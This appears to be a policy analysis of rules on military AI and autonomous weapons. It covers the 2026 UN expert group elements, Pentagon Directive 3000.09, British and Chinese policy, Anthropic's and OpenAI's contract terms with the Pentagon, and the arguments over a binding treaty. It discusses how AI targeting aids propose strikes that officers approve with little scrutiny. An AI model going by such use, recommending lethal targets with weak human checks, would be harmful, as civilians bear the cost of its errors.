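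The law of war already binds the officer who approves a strike, as opponents can point out, but it applies equally to the commander who launches an autonomous weapon, and states still thought it worth writing further measures for that commander. A better objection is that "targeting aid" could cover almost any military software. Maven handles maps, documents and requests to share intelligence as well as targets, and the fault at Minab seems to have been in a database that could have misled planners using paper lists. Negotiators could largely address this by covering only software that proposes particular people or objects for attack. They would still have to decide what to do about a program that only highlights "points of interest" which officers then treat as targets.

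Regulation might also discourage software that protects civilians. An aid that compares new satellite pictures with old target records could have flagged the school, and one surveillance tool reportedly detected the changes there. A rule on software that recommends attacks need not restrict software that only warns against them, but many products will do both.

The most practical objection to adding targeting aids to the negotiations is that the group works by consensus, and governments that rely on these aids would have another reason to block a text. In March 2026, while its forces were using Maven in Iran, the United States refused to accept the term "human control" even for autonomous weapons. Varella sees a connection between the refusal and the use of Maven, which is plausible but unproven. A separate agreement on targeting aids would avoid the risk to the group's text. Until one exists,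 an army can keep a system outside paragraph 25 by designing it to fire only after an officer approves the target, even if that officer catches hardly any of its mistakes.

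## Rules now in force and under negotiation

The 2026 elements do not cover an AI targeting aid that waits for an officer's approval, but the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy does, because it applies to all military AI, including decision-support systems. The United States launched the declaration in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, but China, Russia and India have not.

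Governments that endorse the declaration agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that testing should continue for as long as a system is in service, and that users should be trained well enough to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias. They also agree that armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The training might help the officer who has thirty seconds to approve a target, but the declaration sets no minimum review time or maximum error rate, and governments don't have to report how they have implemented it. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the declaration drew on existing Pentagon policies, so it added few new commitments for the United States.

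### Directive 3000.09

The main Pentagon policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012 and which the department rewrote in January 2023. It does not ban any weapon. It sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target:

- *Semi-autonomous weapons* attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes on a radar chosen by its crew belongs here.
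- *Autonomous weapons* select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The munition that hunts rocket launchers is one.
- *Operator-supervised autonomous weapons* are autonomous weapons that an operator can watch and stop, such as a Phalanx gun in automatic mode.

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development begins. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

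For the launcher-hunting munition, the first review would deal mostly with plans. Officials would check that the design allows the "appropriate levels" of human judgement that the directive requires, and that the munition should finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or ask an operator for more input. They would also want a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. The second review would cover the test results, the crew's training and controls, and a full legal review. If the army later made substantial changes to the algorithms, the types of target or the places of use, the munition would need approval again.

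Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or mass attacks, if they target only materiel (equipment, not people);
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

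Phalanx is exempt from senior review when it protects a destroyer from missiles, but a gun that selected infantry approaching a base as targets would need approval. Another exemption, added in 2023, covers uncrewed vessels. An uncrewed patrol vessel could carry a gun that fires on approaching boats and still be exempt, provided that someone supervised it remotely, because a fishing boat counts as materiel even with a family on board.

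The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The directive lets the deputy secretary judge what is urgent. Congress has no say in individual approvals, but it requires the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive. The Pentagon must also report to Congress each year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons that officials approve and the waivers they grant.

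The 2023 version of the directive seems to have stayed in force through at least the first half of 2026. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon cited it by date in February, and in July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing for an update to its definitions. The institutions around the directive have changed more than its text. The testing office has been cut, and a new board can waive requirements not set by law. Because the directive is policy, not law, the board could in principle waive its requirements. In June President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

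The directive sets no numerical thresholds for its requirements. Tests must show that a weapon is reliable enough given the consequences of a mistaken attack, but the officials who decide what is enough are the same ones who want the weapon's capability. Still, the procedure is more demanding than those most governments have published, and its one real sanction is that any one of three named officials can refuse to let a weapon into service.

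### British and Chinese policy

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. A commander who chooses a valley and a ten-minute limit is involved, so the policy would probably allow her munition. In November 2024 the ministry added a directive, JSP 936, which requires the main parts of the organisation to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of each project.

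The United Kingdom long avoided defining autonomous weapons, and when a House of Lords committee asked for a working definition in 2023, the government declined to adopt one. It has since joined the consensus on paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements. Members of parliament can now cite that paragraph's description when they question ministers, although nothing obliges the ministry to use it domestically.

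China's published policy consists mostly of diplomatic statements. In 2018 it told the expert group that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, which would have left states free to develop them. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it called for weapons to remain under human control. Its 2022 list of five features of unacceptable weapons is also a negotiating position. China has apparently published no approval procedure like the American one, so outsiders cannot tell who in the Chinese armed forces would have to approve a launcher-hunting munition, or on what evidence.

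### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models, a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts, and he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept.

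Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, and on weapons he argued mainly that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that using them this way would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He did not object to the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine. He also accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

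Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use Claude for either purpose and that existing law and policy were enough. They objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations. They argued that a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to decide whether its terms allow a particular use.

The wording mattered because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so "any lawful use" would have covered weapons that Anthropic's terms forbade. The Pentagon's argument about accountability is serious, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. That gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic.

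On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on American systems. Claude was still part of Maven when the bombing of Iran began the next day.

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different procurement law while it considered the case. After these rulings, Anthropic could continue working with other agencies but remained excluded from Pentagon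 contracts. Neither ruling decided whether a language model may select targets.

### What a supplier's contract can regulate

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, accepting use of its models for all lawful purposes. Its published terms bar the Pentagon from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This may forbid very little, because the directive requires appropriate human judgement, not human control of each attack. OpenAI argued that its technical arrangements gave further protection. It supplies the models only through the cloud, so a munition that has lost its radio link cannot use them.

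A supplier and its customer can agree on a restriction in weeks, without the consent of 128 governments, and can extend it to targeting aids. The supplier may also be able to enforce part of it by keeping the model off drones, filtering requests or logging use. A contract could also set a maximum error rate. For example, a company might approve its model for identifying vehicles only in conditions where testers had shown a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000.

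A contract binds only the parties that signed it. The Pentagon replaced a supplier that refused its terms with one that accepted them, and an army can also download an open-weight model whose maker has no practical way to object. On classified networks, the supplier may see little of how officers use the software. If it discovers a breach, it can stop the service or sue, but neither helps the family of someone already killed in a strike. Anthropic's restriction on weapons would not have stopped officers from using Claude to help rank a thousand targets in a day, as long as a person approved each strike.

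### How the 2026 elements passed

On the afternoon of 4 September, it was still doubtful whether the UN expert group would adopt anything. Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) that most countries supported the draft, but the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had also formally asked at least six governments to back its view of the text, which another diplomat took as a sign that it did want consensus.

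The group adopted its report that night, and the following week delegations described what they had conceded. Austria told the United Nations preparatory meeting that important paragraphs were missing. Brazil noted the absence of the references to predictability and reliability, and of the prohibition of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. The draft still contained that prohibition a few hours before the adoption, so delegations apparently removed or weakened it on the last evening. France listed other omissions, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Delegations therefore seem not to have agreed on a rule for which changes need a new review.

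The United States, by contrast, called the outcome a tremendous accomplishment and singled out the description of autonomous weapons and the paragraphs on control and human judgement. It agreed with France that the group needed more time on modified systems. Germany said that, on reflection, it considered the text an excellent result given how easily the process could have failed.

Legally, the elements are conclusions in a working group's report. The group recommended that the review conference endorse them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". A state that ignores them breaks no rule, except where they restate a duty it already has. Panama insisted that nobody could read the elements as weakening existing obligations. A court or a weapons reviewer might still cite them as evidence of how governments understand the law. Colombia wanted the next round of work to build on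 both the report and the Chair's statement about paragraph 25, which would give the statement more weight.

### The decision of 21 November

Governments arrived at the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva with different timetables. On 22 October a group of 50 states led by Ireland had called for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol ready that year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The expert group had only slightly more days than that over the previous three years. On 4 November the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text.

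The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the chair of the conference suggested allowing two years to negotiate a binding protocol. The United Kingdom, France and Germany preferred negotiations that left the legal form open, although France and Germany had also joined the Irish-led call. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) pressed for a binding protocol.

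The talks overran into Saturday, 21 November. The conference adopted the chair's timetable, which gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. It did not adopt the accompanying commitment to a treaty, and postponed the decision on whether the instrument will be legally binding. JURIST reports that the group will recommend a form when it has finished drafting.

The Swiss president of the conference called the agreement on a new mandate a significant step forward. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The new mandate goes further than the last one because the group now has to produce an instrument, rather than formulate elements of one. But any party can still block the result in 2028, and the parties have not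 agreed what happens if one does.

### Counting the supporters of a treaty

Campaigners and journalists quote several figures for support, and they measure different things:

- 156 states voted for a 2025 General Assembly resolution that urged the expert group to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiation".
- 130 states support a legally binding instrument, by the count of Stop Killer Robots that Edwards (2026) cites in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.
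- 98 states supported or were open to negotiating one by the middle of the November conference, according to the coalition's monitoring.
- More than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported. Human Rights Watch's count of 70 parties in September is similar.

There are far fewer outright opponents, about a dozen according to Stop Killer Robots, including the United States, Russia and Israel. The count of 66 or 70 parties is the most relevant to a new protocol, because those parties have a say in the convention's decisions and have accepted a particular starting point.

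Supporters of negotiations may also be numerous enough to force a conference. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, or 65 of 128, can have one convened to consider a new protocol. Panama raised this option in September. The consensus problem would remain, because the states attending would have to agree on how to adopt the protocol, and opponents would insist on the custom of consensus. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned against that route because it could deepen divisions, and South Korea and India fear competing sets of rules.

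### The arguments over a treaty

Supporters of a new treaty argue that existing law leaves too much to each government. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". New Zealand told the September meeting that a treaty would set common standards and last longer than a policy. ICRC (2026) called for a new protocol and warned that the risks of inaction were too great. Several governments also argue that they have already discussed these weapons for more than a decade, and Austria doubted that another round would settle what the last one had not.

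In its November working paper, the United States answered that governments can adopt non-binding rules, and update them as technology changes, faster than binding ones. It also wanted to avoid separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified a treaty. It said no one had shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and argued that autonomous functions, used well, can reduce the risk to civilians. Three years earlier, Breaking Defense reported, American officials had feared that a treaty would hold back useful technology in the countries that obeyed it.

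Russia shares the view that humanitarian law is sufficient and sees advantages in the weapons. In its objections, India told the United Nations meeting that states face different security conditions, that rules should not stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research, and that the group should have enough time to continue deliberating. It also suggested that governments use the forum to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Türkiye also backs the American preference for guidelines.

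The American argument about speed would be more persuasive if governments that prefer non-binding rules had used the freedom to write more precise ones. In September they considered a non-binding text, and the United States and Russia asked for deletions. The concern about separate regimes is real, but it applies to nearly all arms treaties, and states that stay out of a treaty keep their existing duties. Phalanx supports the American case on civilian protection fairly well, because it shoots down missiles that might kill hundreds of people, but it is much weaker evidence for munitions that search inhabited areas.

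Like the treaty's supporters, Singapore wants binding rules, but it doubted that a treaty could be effective without the states that build and operate most of these weapons. This is the hardest objection for supporters to answer. They can point to the mine ban, which changed what many armies bought even though the United States, Russia and China did not join. But several members left the ban once they felt threatened, and autonomous drones are more useful to an army than mines.

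SIPRI (2025) found that governments' positions are more nuanced than simply supporting or opposing a treaty. Switzerland, for example, wants a binding instrument but would accept one that combined binding rules with political commitments. A short treaty could contain the prohibitions, and a separate document, easier to revise, could explain how to test a weapon. This seems the most promising compromise, but it would require the United States and Russia to accept at least one new prohibition, and neither has offered any.

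### Who could set and check a threshold

| Instrument | What it regulates | How strict | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Attacks, and legal review of new weapons | Binding on parties | Each state; courts afterwards | State responsibility; prosecution for war crimes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Development and fielding of autonomous weapons | Binding inside the Pentagon; waivers possible | Senior officials; reports to Congress | Refusal to field; internal discipline |
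| British policy and JSP 936 | Human involvement and ethical risk in military AI | Binding inside the ministry | The ministry | Internal measures |
| China's position papers | A narrow class of autonomous weapons | Statements of policy | The government | None specified |
| Political Declaration | All military AI, including targeting aids | Voluntary | Each endorsing government | Criticism |
| 2026 elements | Lethal autonomous weapons | Non-binding, except where they restate law | Each state | None beyond existing law |
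| Supplier's contract | Uses of one company's model | Binding on the two parties | The supplier, if it can see the use | End of service; lawsuit |

None of these instruments sets a maximum error rate. Suppose a regulator allowed the launcher-hunting munition at most one false engagement for every 10,000 civilian vehicles it examines in conditions like those of its intended use. By the earlier formula, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the munition meets this limit would take about 30,000 independent trials without a false engagement.

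A *national rule* could impose that limit soonest, because the Pentagon already has the test recordings, the specialists and an approval stage at which officials can reject the munition. But the government doing the checking also wants the weapon and can drop the limit, as the Pentagon did with its 1 per cent rule for cluster munitions. Congress could instead write a limit into a statute, which neither the deputy secretary's waiver nor the new board could override, and require an independent office to do the testing. An American law would still not bind any other country's army.

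A *non-binding international text* could settle how to measure the rate: which vehicles count, how to choose the conditions, and what to do after a software update. Governments might accept a shared method sooner than a shared limit, and experts could revise the method every year or two. At the September meeting, the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their legal duties, and these could include test methods. But without publication or outside checks, a government could adopt the method and keep a bad result secret.

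A *binding treaty* could apply the same limit to every party and attach consequences to breaches. Amended Protocol II, the mine protocol, sets a precedent by requiring governments to provide criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. Verification would be difficult, since states that object to sharing source code would probably also resist software inspections. A treaty is better suited to limits whose breach leaves more visible evidence, such as a ban on weapons that search for people, since investigators could look for the target profile in a captured munition.

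Armed forces are acting before the choice is made. In July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for the Pentagon's uncrewed systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It would be the country's twelfth combatant command, the highest level of its military organisation (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026). A memorandum of 30 November sets a target for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

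The new US command will have been buying equipment, training crews and writing procedures for more than a year by the expert group's deadline at the end of 2028. Any threshold governments agree on then will have to apply to weapons already in service, as the mine protocol's limits did. The command's creation does not show that the United States will remove people from decisions to attack, since most military drones still have pilots.
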